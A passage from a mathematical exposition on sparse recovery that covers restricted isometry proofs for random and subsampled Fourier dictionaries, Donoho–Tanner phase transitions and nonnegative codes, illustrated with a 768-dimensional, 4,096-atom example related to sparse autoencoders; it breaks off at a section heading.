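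Multiplying the second coordinate of every atom by 0.1 gives the atoms (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.087) and (−0.5, −0.087). This does not change the solutions of Ah = 0, so l1 minimization still recovers every one-atom code. But the last two atoms are now nearly parallel, and δ_2 is 0.99. Rescaling all the atoms by the same factor cannot bring δ_2 below that.

Zhang points out that y = Ax and Gy = GAx contain the same information for any invertible matrix G, yet some choices of G can make the restricted isometry constant of GA arbitrarily bad. Cahill and colleagues mention a practical case from compressive imaging where a sampling matrix lacks the restricted isometry property but has the same null space as a matrix that has it.

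With noise, the choice of G does matter. If a sensor picks up the second coordinate at a tenth of the strength while the noise stays the same, the last two atoms become hard to tell apart, and a δ_2 near 1 correctly indicates this. This is why Davies and Gribonval expect the property to remain useful for noisy signals.

Cahill and colleagues construct dictionaries that satisfy the null space property by as wide a margin as desired, but for which no invertible G brings δ_2k below a chosen threshold under 1/√2. The proof uses the noise theorem, which implies that if such a G existed, l1 minimization on the original dictionary would obey a certain error bound, but on these dictionaries it violates that bound.

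Davies and Gribonval say these conditions are pessimistic because they assume four worst cases at once: the worst coefficients with given signs, the worst sign pattern on a given support, the worst support of a given size, and the worst dictionary with a given restricted isometry constant.

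## Why random matrices have the restricted isometry property

A large dictionary has too many supports to check the restricted isometry property on each one, but a dictionary with random entries almost certainly has the property once d is at least a constant times k log(n/k). *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) proves this by starting with one fixed code and extending the result first to all codes on one support, then to all supports.

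### One fixed code

Let the entries of A be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that every atom has length close to one. Fix a code x of length one before drawing A. Each coordinate of Ax is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, with variance 1/d, and the d coordinates are independent of each other. ‖Ax‖² is therefore the average of d independent squared standard Gaussians. Its mean is 1, and the probability that it misses 1 by ε or more is at most

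2 exp(−c(ε)d), where c(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6.

For d = 768, this inequality implies that an error of 20% or more has probability at most 0.26%, and an error of 50% or more has probability at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same inequality is used to prove the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a suitable random map to a lower dimension nearly preserves all distances within a finite set of points.

### All codes on one support

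There are infinitely many unit vectors on a fixed support of k positions, so we can't add up their failure probabilities. Baraniuk and colleagues replace them with a finite net, a set of unit vectors on the support chosen so that every unit vector there lies within δ/4 of a vector in the net.

We build a net by adding unit vectors, each more than δ/4 away from all earlier ones, until no more fit. The balls of radius δ/8 around these points don't overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + δ/8. Comparing volumes shows there are at most (1 + 8/δ)^k points, which is less than (12/δ)^k.

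We apply the bound for a fixed code to every net point, with ε = δ/2. Every net point q then satisfies 1 − δ/2 ≤ ‖Aq‖ ≤ 1 + δ/2, except with probability at most 2(12/δ)^k exp(−c(δ/2)d).

This control extends to the points between. Let L be the largest value of ‖Ax‖ over unit vectors on the support, let x attain it, and let q be the net point nearest to x. The difference x − q has length at most δ/4 and lies on the same support, so ‖A(x − q)‖ is at most Lδ/4. Therefore

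L ≤ 1 + δ/2 + Lδ/4,

which gives L ≤ 1 + δ. In the other direction, every unit vector on the support satisfies ‖Ax‖ ≥ 1 − δ/2 − (1 + δ)δ/4 ≥ 1 − δ. These bounds are for lengths, and squaring them gives a restricted isometry constant of at most 3δ.

### All supports at once

There are at most (en/k)^k supports of size k. Adding up their failure probabilities gives a total of at most

2 exp(k[log(en/k) + log(12/δ)] − c(δ/2)d).

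This is small once d is somewhat larger than k[log(en/k) + log(12/δ)]/c(δ/2). The term k log(en/k) is the logarithm of the number of supports, and k log(12/δ) is the logarithm of the size of one net. The factor 1/c(δ/2), roughly 16/δ², comes from the concentration bound. For a fixed δ, the net term is only a constant multiple of k, so d of order k log(n/k) is enough. The coherence rule applied to the same random dictionary requires d of order k² log n.

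No dictionary can have the restricted isometry property with d of smaller order than k log(n/k). Baraniuk and colleagues deduce this from a theorem of Garnaev and Gluskin in approximation theory, but a volume argument also works. There are at least (n/4k)^(k/2) supports of size k such that any two share fewer than k/2 positions. Each support gives a code whose k nonzero weights all equal 1/√k. Any two of these codes are more than 1 apart, and their difference is 2k-sparse. If δ_2k is below 1, their signals are at least √(1 − δ_2k) apart and all lie in a ball of radius √(1 + δ_2k). The number of such points that fit in the ball is at most exponential in d, so d must be at least a constant times k log(n/k).

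The constant in this argument is small. With n = 4,096, k = 40 and δ_2k = 1/√2, the argument gives a lower bound of only 37 dimensions, while uniqueness alone requires 80.

The dependence on δ is also nearly optimal. *New and improved Johnson-Lindenstrauss embeddings via the Restricted Isometry Property* (Krahmer and Ward, 2010) shows that d must grow like 1/δ² as δ shrinks, up to a factor of log(1/δ).

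### The guarantee in 768 dimensions

Cai and Zhang's theorem guarantees l1 recovery of every k-sparse code when δ_2k is below 1/√2. Scaling all atoms equally doesn't affect recovery, so it is enough for ‖Ax‖ to stay between 1 − 0.414 and 1 + 0.414 for all unit-length 2k-sparse codes.

With the constants above, the net proof can't guarantee this in 768 dimensions even for k = 1. For n = 4,096 and k = 40, it would need about 72,000 dimensions.

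Gaussian entries allow a sharper estimate. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candès and Tao bound the extreme values of ‖Ax‖ on a support directly, without a net. For unit codes on a fixed set of s atoms, ‖Ax‖ stays between

1 − √(s/d) − t and 1 + √(s/d) + t,

except with probability 2 exp(−dt²/2). Their version has a small error term, which Gordon's theorem on Gaussian processes removes. Bandeira and colleagues use the same theorem to prove the restricted isometry property for Gaussian matrices.

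In the running example, adding up the failure probabilities over all supports gives a guarantee for k = 2, one atom fewer than the coherence rule typically gives for random atoms. For k = 40, the estimate would require about 7,900 dimensions, which is more than the number of atoms.

The better growth rate only shows in larger dictionaries. The next table keeps n/d at the value in the running example and gives the largest k for which each method guarantees l1 recovery of every k-sparse code:

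| d | n | Coherence, best conceivable dictionary | Coherence, random dictionary | Restricted isometry, Gaussian dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 4,096 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 7,680 | 40,960 | 49 | 7 | 27 |
| 76,800 | 409,600 | 154 | 20 | 274 |
| 768,000 | 4,096,000 | 486 | 59 | about 2,740 |

In the last column, k grows in proportion to d, with about 280 dimensions needed per active atom. The values in the coherence columns grow like √d, or slightly slower for random atoms. The restricted isometry guarantee exceeds the best possible coherence guarantee once d passes about 24,000.

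The estimate is weak mostly because it has to cover so many supports. For a single set of 80 atoms in 768 dimensions, √(s/d) is 0.32, which is below the allowed 0.414. But covering all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of this size requires t to be about 1.01. The lower limit 1 − 0.32 − 1.01 is then negative, so the estimate doesn't even rule out that some set of 80 atoms is linearly dependent, although this has probability zero.

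Adding up the failure probabilities of all supports overestimates the chance that any support fails, because two supports that share 79 of their 80 atoms nearly always succeed or fail together. Bah and Tanner (2010) get sharper bounds in *Improved Bounds on Restricted Isometry Constants for Gaussian Matrices* by grouping supports that overlap heavily.

Better counting can't bring the bound for all supports down to the typical value, though, because some supports are much worse than typical ones. Take one atom together with the 79 others whose inner products with it are largest in absolute value. For random unit atoms in the running example, the Gram matrix of these 80 atoms has an eigenvalue of about 2.3, compared with a maximum of 1.7 for a typical set, so δ_80 is at least about 1.3.

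### Other random entries

The proof uses the Gaussian distribution only in its first step, so it also works for any random matrix that satisfies the same kind of concentration bound for a fixed code. Baraniuk and colleagues give two examples with the same c(ε) as Gaussian entries. In one, each entry is ±1/√d with equal probability. In the other, each entry is zero with probability 2/3 and otherwise ±√(3/d).

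More generally, the entries can be subgaussian, which means that large values are at most about as likely as for a Gaussian. *A Simple Proof that Random Matrices are Democratic* (Davenport, Laska and colleagues, 2009) defines a random variable X as subgaussian if the mean of exp(tX) is at most exp(C²t²/2) for some constant C and every t. Every bounded distribution with mean zero qualifies. The required number of rows is still of order k log(n/k), but the constant factor depends on C.

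Davenport and colleagues also show that part of the dictionary need not be random. They prove the restricted isometry property for a dictionary that combines the d coordinate vectors with a Gaussian matrix. For a fixed code, the inner product between its coordinate part and its random part is Gaussian, so it concentrates as well.

Adamczak, Litvak, Pajor and Tomczak-Jaegermann (2009) extended the result beyond subgaussian entries to a wider class of matrices with independent columns. The entries within a column may depend on each other, and their tails may decay only exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian's. For example, the columns can be random points from a convex body, after a linear change of coordinates that gives them equal variance in every direction. The result covers k up to order d/log²(n/d), which is smaller than the range for Gaussian entries by one logarithmic factor.

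### Rows sampled from a Fourier matrix

In applications such as magnetic resonance imaging, the physics fixes the form of the measurements, and we can choose only which ones to take. The standard model keeps d random rows of an n-by-n Fourier matrix and rescales them. The Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1 before scaling, is another common choice. Both allow fast multiplication and need little storage.

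The net proof gives a much worse result here. Scale the full matrix H so that all its entries have absolute value 1. For a unit-length k-sparse code x, the squares of the n entries of Hx average 1, but a single square can be as large as k. For some codes, Hx is zero outside n/k rows, and a random sample of d rows misses all of these with probability about exp(−d/k), which is far larger than the exp(−cd) for Gaussian entries. The sum of such probabilities over all supports is small only if d is at least of order k² log(n/k), so k is again limited to roughly the square root of d.

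Better proofs exploit the fact that few codes concentrate on so few rows. Candès and Tao first showed that order k log⁶n rows are enough, and Haviv and Regev (2015), in *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices*, reduced this to k log²k log n. The best current bound is from Burstein, Iosevich and Krause (2026), in *Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent*. For a fixed δ, they need order

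k log(2k) log(2en/k)

rows. If k grows like a fixed power of n, this saves a factor of order log n over the bound of Haviv and Regev. The result holds for any orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, up to scaling.

Burstein and colleagues replace the net with a procedure that predicts the approximate sizes of the entries of Hx, and they record only the corrections it needs. The total number of corrections, weighted by the squared size of the entries, is at most of order k log(2en/k). Recording where the corrections fall among the sampled rows contributes the further factor log(2k). Apart from logarithms, their explicit bound grows like δ⁻⁵ as δ shrinks, which they say can be improved to about δ⁻².

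For Hadamard matrices, both logarithms are necessary over a wide range of k. Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues prove in *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices* (2019) that order k log k log(n/k) rows are needed when k and n/k both exceed a certain power of log n.

Their proof labels the rows and columns of the matrix with binary strings and looks at subspaces, which are sets of strings closed under addition modulo 2. The k columns in a subspace sum to zero outside n/k rows, so if none of those rows is sampled, the k atoms sum to zero. For one subspace, this happens with probability about exp(−d/k), but the logarithm of the number of subspaces is of order log k log(n/k). So if d is below a small constant times k log k log(n/k), the sample almost certainly contains none of these rows for some subspace.

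The running example is large enough for this to happen. Suppose the dictionary consists of 768 random rows of the 4,096-by-4,096 Hadamard matrix. Changing the signs of the 64 columns in a subspace can move the nonzero rows of their sum to any of 64 disjoint sets. If the sample misses any one of these sets, the 64 columns are linearly dependent. On average, about 20 million sets of 64 atoms are dependent for this reason. Splitting such a set in half gives one signal with two 32-atom codes, whereas a Gaussian dictionary of this size has no such collisions up to k = 384.

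It is still open whether the ordinary Fourier matrix needs both logarithms. Rao (2019), in *Improved Lower Bounds for the Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices*, proves a lower bound of order k log k log n/log p for Fourier matrices on vectors over a field with p elements, where k lies between about log²n and n^(1/3). The Hadamard matrix is the case p = 2. The ordinary Fourier matrix of prime size n is the case p = n, where the bound falls to k log k. Bandeira, Lewis and Mixon prove a better lower bound for the ordinary Fourier matrix, of order k log n, and many researchers conjecture that this many rows are enough. The Hadamard argument doesn't carry over because it needs very many subspaces, whereas the cyclic group behind the ordinary Fourier matrix has at most one subgroup of each size.

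### What the proof assumes

All the assumptions are about the dictionary. The codes may depend on it in any way, because the last step covers every k-sparse code at once. This removes the worry about coefficients that are tied to the dictionary, which the dimension-counting argument could not exclude. For the dictionary itself, the Gaussian and subgaussian proofs need three things:

- Independence. The exponent in the concentration bound is proportional to d because Ax has d independent coordinates. If all atoms lay in a random 100-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space, the exponent would be proportional to 100. Sampled Fourier rows are independent of each other, but the entries within a row are not, which costs extra logarithms.
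- Isotropy. The mean of ‖Ax‖² must equal ‖x‖² for every code, so different atoms can't tend to point the same way. Suppose each atom has an inner product of 0.2 with one common direction and is otherwise random. Two atoms then have an average inner product of only 0.04, about the size of a typical inner product between random atoms. But these small overlaps all have the same sign, and a unit-length code with 80 equal weights gives a signal with squared length of about 4.2.
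- Light tails. With thousands of atoms and an astronomical number of supports, even rare large entries will show up somewhere. Rescaling every atom to length one fixes the lengths, but an atom with most of its length in one coordinate still overlaps strongly with any other atom that is large in the same place.

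## Donoho–Tanner phase transitions and the faces of random polytopes

In the running example, the restricted isometry argument guarantees l1 recovery for only two active atoms, but the true limit for typical codes is about 180. For Gaussian dictionaries, we can calculate this limit by treating l1 minimization as a question about polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons and polyhedra.

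### Codes as points on a cross-polytope

Multiplying a signal by a positive number multiplies all its codes by the same number, so it is enough to study codes whose entries have absolute values that sum to one. These codes form the surface of the cross-polytope, the n-dimensional version of the octahedron. It has 2n vertices, two for each atom, with weights 1 and −1. The codes with a given support of k atoms and given signs fill one face, which has k vertices and k − 1 dimensions.

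The dictionary A projects the cross-polytope into d dimensions, producing a polytope P, the smallest convex set that contains every atom and its negative. Some faces of the cross-polytope become faces of P, while others end up inside it. In *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*, Donoho (2006) describes the faces that end up inside as "swallowed up". l1 minimization recovers the codes on a face if and only if that face becomes a face of P.

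To see why, take a code x on a surviving face, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, and let y be its signal. Flip the sign of each active atom with a negative weight, so that y is a weighted average of k signed atoms. Because these atoms span a face of P, some vector v has inner product exactly 1 with each of them and strictly between −1 and 1 with every other atom. Since y is a weighted average of the signed atoms, ⟨v, y⟩ = 1. Any code x′ for y satisfies ⟨v, y⟩ = Σ x′ⱼ⟨v, aⱼ⟩ ≤ Σ |x′ⱼ|, so its absolute values sum to at least 1. The sum equals 1 only if x′ uses the same signed atoms. These are linearly independent, so x is the only code for y that reaches this minimum.

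Now suppose the face does not survive. If the atoms are in general position, y lies strictly inside P, and it stays inside when we multiply it by a number slightly above 1. Some code therefore reproduces y with a sum of absolute values below 1, and l1 minimization does not return x. This happened in the example with five atoms in three dimensions.

For a given support and sign pattern, l1 minimization recovers either all codes or none, whatever the sizes of their weights. The running example has about 3 × 10¹⁰⁸ combinations of 40 positions and 40 signs, and each corresponds to a face that either survives or doesn't.

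### An octahedron projected to the plane

For three atoms in the plane, the cross-polytope is an octahedron with six vertices, 12 edges and eight triangles. If the atoms are 120 degrees apart, the projection shows the octahedron face-on, with one triangle in front and the opposite triangle behind it, and the outline is a regular hexagon.

All six vertices of the octahedron project to corners of the hexagon, so l1 minimization recovers every one-atom code. It does so for any dictionary of distinct unit-length atoms in which no atom is the negative of another, because a point on a sphere is never in the convex hull of other points on that sphere.

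Six of the 12 edges become sides of the hexagon. Each joins an atom to the negative of another atom, so l1 minimization recovers two-atom codes whose weights have opposite signs. The other six edges are the sides of the front and back triangles, and they cross the inside of the hexagon. They correspond to codes whose two weights have the same sign, which l1 minimization does not recover. For example, the code a₁ + a₂ has an l1 norm of 2, but the same vector can be written as −a₃, with an l1 norm of 1.

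When a face survives, its code has the smallest sum of absolute values, but it may not be the unique sparsest code. For example, if a₃ = −a₁ − a₂, the signal a₁ − a₂ also equals 2a₁ + a₃, and both codes use two atoms. l1 minimization returns the first because its absolute values sum to 2, while the second's sum to 3. When k is below d and the atoms are in general position, the dimension count rules out equally sparse alternatives for almost all weights.

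### Neighborliness

A polytope is k-neighborly if every k of its vertices span a face. In three dimensions, only a tetrahedron has an edge between every two vertices, but in four dimensions such polytopes exist with any number of vertices. Donoho gives the standard construction, which places points on the curve (t, t², …, t^d). Their convex hull is ⌊d/2⌋-neighborly for any number of points.

The negative of each vertex of P is also a vertex, and the segment between them passes through the centre, so no proper face contains both. P is centrally k-neighborly if every k vertices that include no opposite pair span a face. If P also has all 2n vertices, every k-vertex face of the cross-polytope remains a face after projection, so l1 minimization recovers every k-sparse code. Having all 2n vertices and being centrally k-neighborly is equivalent to the null space property of order k.

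Central neighborliness is harder to achieve than uniqueness. Donoho cites McMullen and Shephard's upper bound on k of ⌊(d + 1)/3⌋. For d = 768 the bound is 256, so in any dictionary of 4,096 atoms, l1 minimization must fail to recover at least one 257-atom code, even though codes with up to 384 atoms are unique in a Gaussian dictionary. The limit is lower when n is much larger than d. Linial and Novik, in *How Neighborly Can a Centrally Symmetric Polytope Be?*, prove that the best possible k is of order d/(1 + log(n/d)).

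These limits apply when every face must survive. If we only ask that nearly all faces survive, k can be much larger.

### Counting the faces that survive

A random projection of the octahedron to a plane loses an edge if the line of projection through that edge enters the octahedron's interior. At each edge, the octahedron fills a wedge of about 109.5 degrees out of 360. The line extends in both directions, so it enters the wedge with probability 2 × 109.5/360 ≈ 0.61. Each edge therefore survives with probability 0.39, and on average 4.7 of the 12 edges survive.

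Affentranger and Schneider's formula extends this calculation to any number of dimensions. It uses two kinds of angle, both measured as fractions of a full turn:

- The internal angle of a face G at a smaller face F is the fraction of directions from F, within the flat space containing G, that lead into G. For the octahedron and one of its edges, it is 109.5/360.
- The external angle of the cross-polytope at G is the fraction of directions perpendicular to G in which G is the outermost part of the polytope. If G is the whole polytope, this is 1.

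The expected number of lost faces is twice a sum over pairs of faces F and G, where F has the size being counted and G contains F and has dimension d + 1, d + 3, d + 5 and so on. Each pair contributes the internal angle of F in G times the external angle of G. For the octahedron with d = 2, the only such G is the octahedron itself, which gives the calculation above.

In high dimensions, the number of faces G that contain a given F grows exponentially, but the angles shrink exponentially. If the angles shrink faster, the expected fraction of lost faces tends to zero. The weak threshold is the value of k/d at which the two rates are equal. Donoho proved that below this threshold, nearly all faces survive as d, n and k grow in proportion. *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) describes the regime above it, where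 a fixed fraction of the faces is lost. Requiring every face to survive gives a lower value, the strong threshold.

When n = 2d, the weak threshold is k/d = 0.3848. As n falls towards d, the threshold rises towards 1, and Donoho calculates that it passes 1/2 when d/n is about 0.70. Above that ratio, l1 minimization recovers most codes with slightly more than d/2 active atoms, although some codes of that size are not unique.

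Every face has the same chance of surviving a random projection, so the expected fraction that survive equals the probability that l1 minimization recovers a code with one fixed support and sign pattern. The weak threshold therefore gives a non-uniform guarantee, and also describes what happens to most supports and sign patterns in a typical dictionary.

### A formula for the threshold

The angle formulas are hard to evaluate. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the Edge*, derive the same threshold in a simpler form. If g is a standard normal variable and (u)₊ means u when u is positive and zero otherwise, recovery changes from likely to unlikely near

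d = min over τ ≥ 0 of k(1 + τ²) + (n − k) E[(|g| − τ)₊²].

Their proof starts from a single code x. The directions in which a small step from x does not increase the sum of absolute values form a cone, called the descent cone. l1 minimization fails if some nonzero h in this cone satisfies Ah = 0. For a Gaussian dictionary, the solutions of Ah = 0 form a random subspace of dimension n − d, so the question is whether this subspace meets the cone anywhere except at the origin.

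Two random subspaces share a line if their dimensions add up to more than n, and otherwise almost surely share only the origin. Amelunxen and colleagues prove that cones behave in nearly the same way if we measure their size by the statistical dimension, which is the average squared length of the projection of a standard normal vector onto the cone. The statistical dimension of a p-dimensional subspace is p. For the set of all nonnegative vectors with n coordinates it is n/2, because projection keeps the positive coordinates and sets the negative ones to zero. The subspace of dimension n − d is therefore likely to meet the descent cone only at the origin if the cone's statistical dimension is below d, and likely to meet it elsewhere too if it is above d.

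The formula estimates the statistical dimension of the descent cone. The squared length of a vector's projection onto a cone equals its squared distance from the polar cone, the set of vectors that form an angle of at least 90 degrees with everything in the cone. For the descent cone at x, the polar cone consists of vectors that equal τ times the sign of x on the support and lie between −τ and τ elsewhere, for some τ ≥ 0. The expected squared distance from a standard normal vector to the vectors with a fixed τ is the sum of 1 + τ² for each position on the support and E[(|g| − τ)₊²] for each position off it, where g is a standard normal variable.

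Choosing the best single τ after averaging, instead of the best τ for each vector, makes the result slightly too large. Amelunxen and colleagues show that this error is at most 2√(n/k), which is under 10 dimensions at the threshold in the running example.

At the best τ, the formula simplifies to

d = k + (n − k) P(|g| > τ).

Stojnic (2013), in *A rigorous geometry-probability equivalence in characterization of ℓ1-optimization*, proves that an equation equivalent to this one gives exactly the same threshold as the angle calculation.

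For d = 768 and n = 4,096, the solution is k ≈ 182 with τ ≈ 1.44. The active positions contribute 182 × 3.075 ≈ 560 and the inactive ones 3,914 × 0.0531 ≈ 208, for a total of 768. The simplified form gives the same total, since 3,914 × 0.1497 ≈ 586 and 182 + 586 = 768.

The coherence rule gives no guarantee beyond 15 active atoms. With 40 active atoms, the l1 threshold is about 246 dimensions, roughly three times the 80 that uniqueness requires.

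### The same formula in denoising

The formula also appears in a problem without a dictionary. Suppose we observe n numbers, k of them nonzero, each with added standard normal noise. Soft thresholding estimates each number by moving its observed value towards zero by τ, stopping at zero. The mean squared error is E[(|g| − τ)₊²] for a number that is zero. For a nonzero number it is at most 1 + τ², which it approaches as the number grows in size. So the formula gives the smallest worst-case total error that soft thresholding can achieve over all choices of τ.

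*Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2013) explains the match through approximate message passing. This algorithm recovers a code by repeatedly forming a noisy version of the whole code, denoising it and using the result to correct the next estimate. With soft thresholding as the denoiser, it succeeds when d is above the worst-case denoising error and fails when d is below it, so it has the same threshold as l1 minimization. The paper extends the rule to other denoisers, which have their own thresholds.

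### How sharp the transition is

Amelunxen and colleagues also bound the width of the transition. l1 minimization recovers a fixed code with probability at least 1 − η if d exceeds the statistical dimension by √(8 log(4/η)) × √n, and with probability at most η if d falls below it by the same amount. The width is of order √n, so it shrinks relative to d as the problem grows.

The theorem's constants are conservative, so in the running example with η = 0.01, the margin is 443 dimensions and the theorem guarantees 99% success only up to k = 57. For 40 active atoms, it bounds the failure probability below 0.1%. This means that l1 minimization fails for fewer than one in a thousand combinations of support and signs, on average over dictionaries, so it can fail for more than 1% of combinations in at most one dictionary in ten.

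The actual transition is much narrower. When we project a standard normal vector onto the descent cone, the result lands in a face of the cone, and the dimension of that face is random. Its mean is the statistical dimension, and the probability that l1 minimization succeeds is close to the probability that the face has fewer than d dimensions. At k = 182 in the running example, this random dimension has a standard deviation of about 25. A normal approximation then gives these success rates:

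| Active atoms k | Approximate probability of l1 recovery |
| --- | --- |
| 169 | 95% |
| 182 | 50% |
| 196 | 5% |

Experiments agree with the predicted location of the phase transition even for small dictionaries. Amelunxen and colleagues solved random problems with n = 100 and many combinations of d and k, and the predicted curve almost coincides with the line where half of the trials succeeded.

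The theorem assumes exact signals and Gaussian atoms. For d = 768, the lengths of Gaussian atoms vary by only about 2.5%, so they are close to the unit-length atoms of the running example. Learned atoms may behave differently from Gaussian ones.

### Nonnegative codes

Most SAEs produce codes without negative weights. If we know that the code is nonnegative, we can minimize the sum of the weights over nonnegative codes only, which leaves fewer alternatives to the true code.

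Nonnegative codes whose weights sum to one form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one vertex for each of the n atoms. Its projection is the convex hull of the atoms without their negatives. Leroux (2023), in *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope*, uses a standard test for whether a set of vertices spans a face of such a polytope: the flat through those vertices must not meet the convex hull of the others. A support is therefore lost if some combination of its atoms, with weights of either sign that sum to one, equals a weighted average of the other atoms.

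In the formula for the threshold, g replaces |g|:

d = min over τ ≥ 0 of k(1 + τ²) + (n − k) E[(g − τ)₊²].

The change affects only the inactive positions. A zero weight can now move only upwards, so large negative values of g no longer count.

In the running example, requiring the codes to be nonnegative raises the threshold from 182 to about 243 active atoms. The minimum is at τ ≈ 1.10, where the active positions contribute about 534 and the inactive ones about 234, for a total of 768. For 40 active atoms, the number of dimensions needed falls from 246 to 210. When n = 2d, Donoho and Tanner give a threshold of k/d = 0.5581 for nonnegative codes, compared with 0.3848 for signed codes.

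### When nonnegativity alone is enough

Sometimes a signal has only one nonnegative code, so there is no need to minimize anything. Donoho and Tanner (2008) study when this happens in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*. The nonnegative vectors form the orthant, and a nonnegative code is the only one for its signal exactly when the smallest face of the orthant containing it remains a face of the same dimension after projection.

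Here the statistical dimension is easy to calculate. Starting from a nonnegative code with k active atoms, the k active weights can move either way, and the other n − k weights can only increase. The cone of allowed directions has statistical dimension k + (n − k)/2 = (n + k)/2. This is below d when

k < 2d − n.

If the dictionary has more than twice as many atoms as dimensions, no positive k satisfies this condition.

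For Gaussian dictionaries, and for many other random dictionaries whose entries are symmetric around zero, Donoho and Tanner also have an exact result for every size. The probability that a given k-atom code has a nonnegative competitor equals the probability of at most n − d − 1 heads in n − k − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For k = 40 in the running example, this means at most 3,327 heads in 4,055 tosses, so the probability that the code has no nonnegative competitor is below 10⁻³⁹⁰. Nonnegativity therefore helps here only if we also minimize the sum of the weights.

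Donoho and Tanner prove, though, that if a row of ones is added to a Gaussian dictionary, the simplex threshold applies to uniqueness among all nonnegative codes. The added row measures the sum of the weights, so every nonnegative code for the signal has the same sum, and minimizing that sum excludes none of them.

Atoms that all share a component along one direction have the same effect. If each atom's inner product with that direction is 0.2, the signal's is 0.2 times the sum of the weights. The shared component spoils the restricted isometry property, but if the atoms are otherwise Gaussian, a typical nonnegative code with up to about 240 active atoms is still the only nonnegative code for its signal.

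A suitable deterministic design can do even better. If d is odd and the rows are the d lowest-frequency sines and cosines, including a constant row, every nonnegative code with up to (d − 1)/2 active atoms is the only nonnegative code for its signal. With d = 767 and n = 4,096, this holds for up to 383 active atoms, even though adjacent atoms have an inner product of about 0.94. The reason is again the neighborliness of points on a curve.

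However, this kind of uniqueness is fragile. In that dictionary, the average of an atom's two neighbours differs from the atom by less than 8% of the atom's length. A code that uses the atom is therefore indistinguishable from one that uses its neighbours at the reconstruction errors typical of SAEs.

### Many more atoms than dimensions

When n is much larger than d, Donoho and Tanner's earlier paper gives a simple approximation to the weak threshold:

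k ≈ d/(2 log(n/d)).

l1 minimization needs about 2 log(n/d) dimensions per active atom. The logarithm comes from the choice of τ. With many inactive positions, τ has to be large enough that standard normal values rarely exceed it, which requires τ² of about 2 log(n/k). Each active position then adds 1 + τ² to the number of dimensions needed. Replacing n/k by n/d makes no difference to leading order.

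This table keeps d at 768 and varies the number of atoms:

| Atoms n | Threshold, codes with signs | Threshold, nonnegative codes | d/(2 log(n/d)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,536 | 296 | 429 | 554 |
| 4,096 | 182 | 243 | 229 |
| 76,800 | 82 | 95 | 83 |
| 768,000 | 56 | 62 | 56 |

The approximation is 26% too high for signed codes in the running example, but within 2% once there are 100 atoms per dimension. The benefit of nonnegativity shrinks as n grows, from 45% in the first row to about 10% in the last. Ignoring negative values of g halves the chance that an inactive position exceeds τ, and when τ is large, a small increase in τ also halves it.

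Adding atoms lowers the threshold slowly. Going from 4,096 to 768,000 atoms makes the dictionary almost 190 times larger but lowers the threshold only by a factor of a little over three. Even with 1,000 atoms per dimension, l1 minimization typically recovers codes with about 50 active atoms, while a coherence bound can guarantee recovery for at most 14.

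## How far the phase transitions hold beyond Gaussian matrices

The l1 threshold of about 182 active atoms in the running example was calculated for Gaussian dictionaries. The calculation uses angle formulas that require a matrix whose distribution stays the same under rotation, and few dictionaries used in practice have this symmetry. Researchers have nevertheless found the same threshold in experiments with many other dictionaries. This agreement is called universality, and mathematicians have proved part of it.

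### The 2009 experiments

Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested eight kinds of non-Gaussian random matrix:

- Five have independent entries. In one the entries are 0 or 1, in another they are 1 or −1, and in three "ternary" kinds they are −1, 0 or 1, with a third, three fifths or nine tenths of the entries equal to zero.
- Two consist of random rows of a larger orthogonal matrix, either a discrete cosine matrix or a Hadamard matrix.
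- In the last kind, called expander matrices, each column has ones in a fifteenth of its positions and zeros elsewhere.

For each problem they drew a dictionary, a random support and random weights, computed the signal, and gave it to a linear programming solver along with the dictionary. They counted a success if the solver's code matched the original to six digits. The dictionaries had 200, 400 or 1,600 atoms (256 or 512 for Hadamard rows). At each combination of d, n and k they solved 200 problems and compared the success rate with that of 1,000 Gaussian problems of the same size. In total they solved 2,948,000 problems, which took 6.8 years of processor time.

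With 1,600 atoms, the Gaussian dictionaries reached a 50% success rate within two atoms of the predicted threshold, for d/n between 0.2 and 0.8. The other dictionaries' curves look the same to the eye, for both signed and nonnegative codes.

Statistical tests found that, at a fixed size, the success rates of most non-Gaussian matrices drift slightly away from the Gaussian rates as d/n changes. The standardised differences shrink roughly like 1/√n, and adding a term that does not shrink did not significantly improve the fit. Donoho and Tanner therefore reject exact agreement at finite sizes, but their data are consistent with agreement in the limit as n grows.

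The largest deviations came from small dictionaries with few nonzero entries. This table gives the number of active atoms at which the success rate for signed codes was closest to 50%:

| d | n | Gaussian | Ternary, nine tenths zeros | Expander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 200 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 200 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 | 200 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| 160 | 1,600 | 30 | 29 | 31 |

Zero and duplicated atoms explain the first row. When d = 20, a sparse ternary atom is entirely zero with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% and has a single nonzero entry with probability 27%. About 54 of the 200 atoms have a single nonzero entry, which can be in only 20 positions, so most of these atoms are copies of each other up to sign. l1 minimization can't uniquely recover a code that uses a zero or duplicated atom. When d = 160, the chance that any of the 1,600 atoms is zero is below one in 10,000, and the threshold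 is almost equal to the Gaussian value.

At d = 60, about 30% of the ternary dictionaries still contain a zero atom. Their spark is 1, so the spark rule guarantees nothing, yet l1 minimization recovers about half of the 16-atom codes.

### A proof for independent entries

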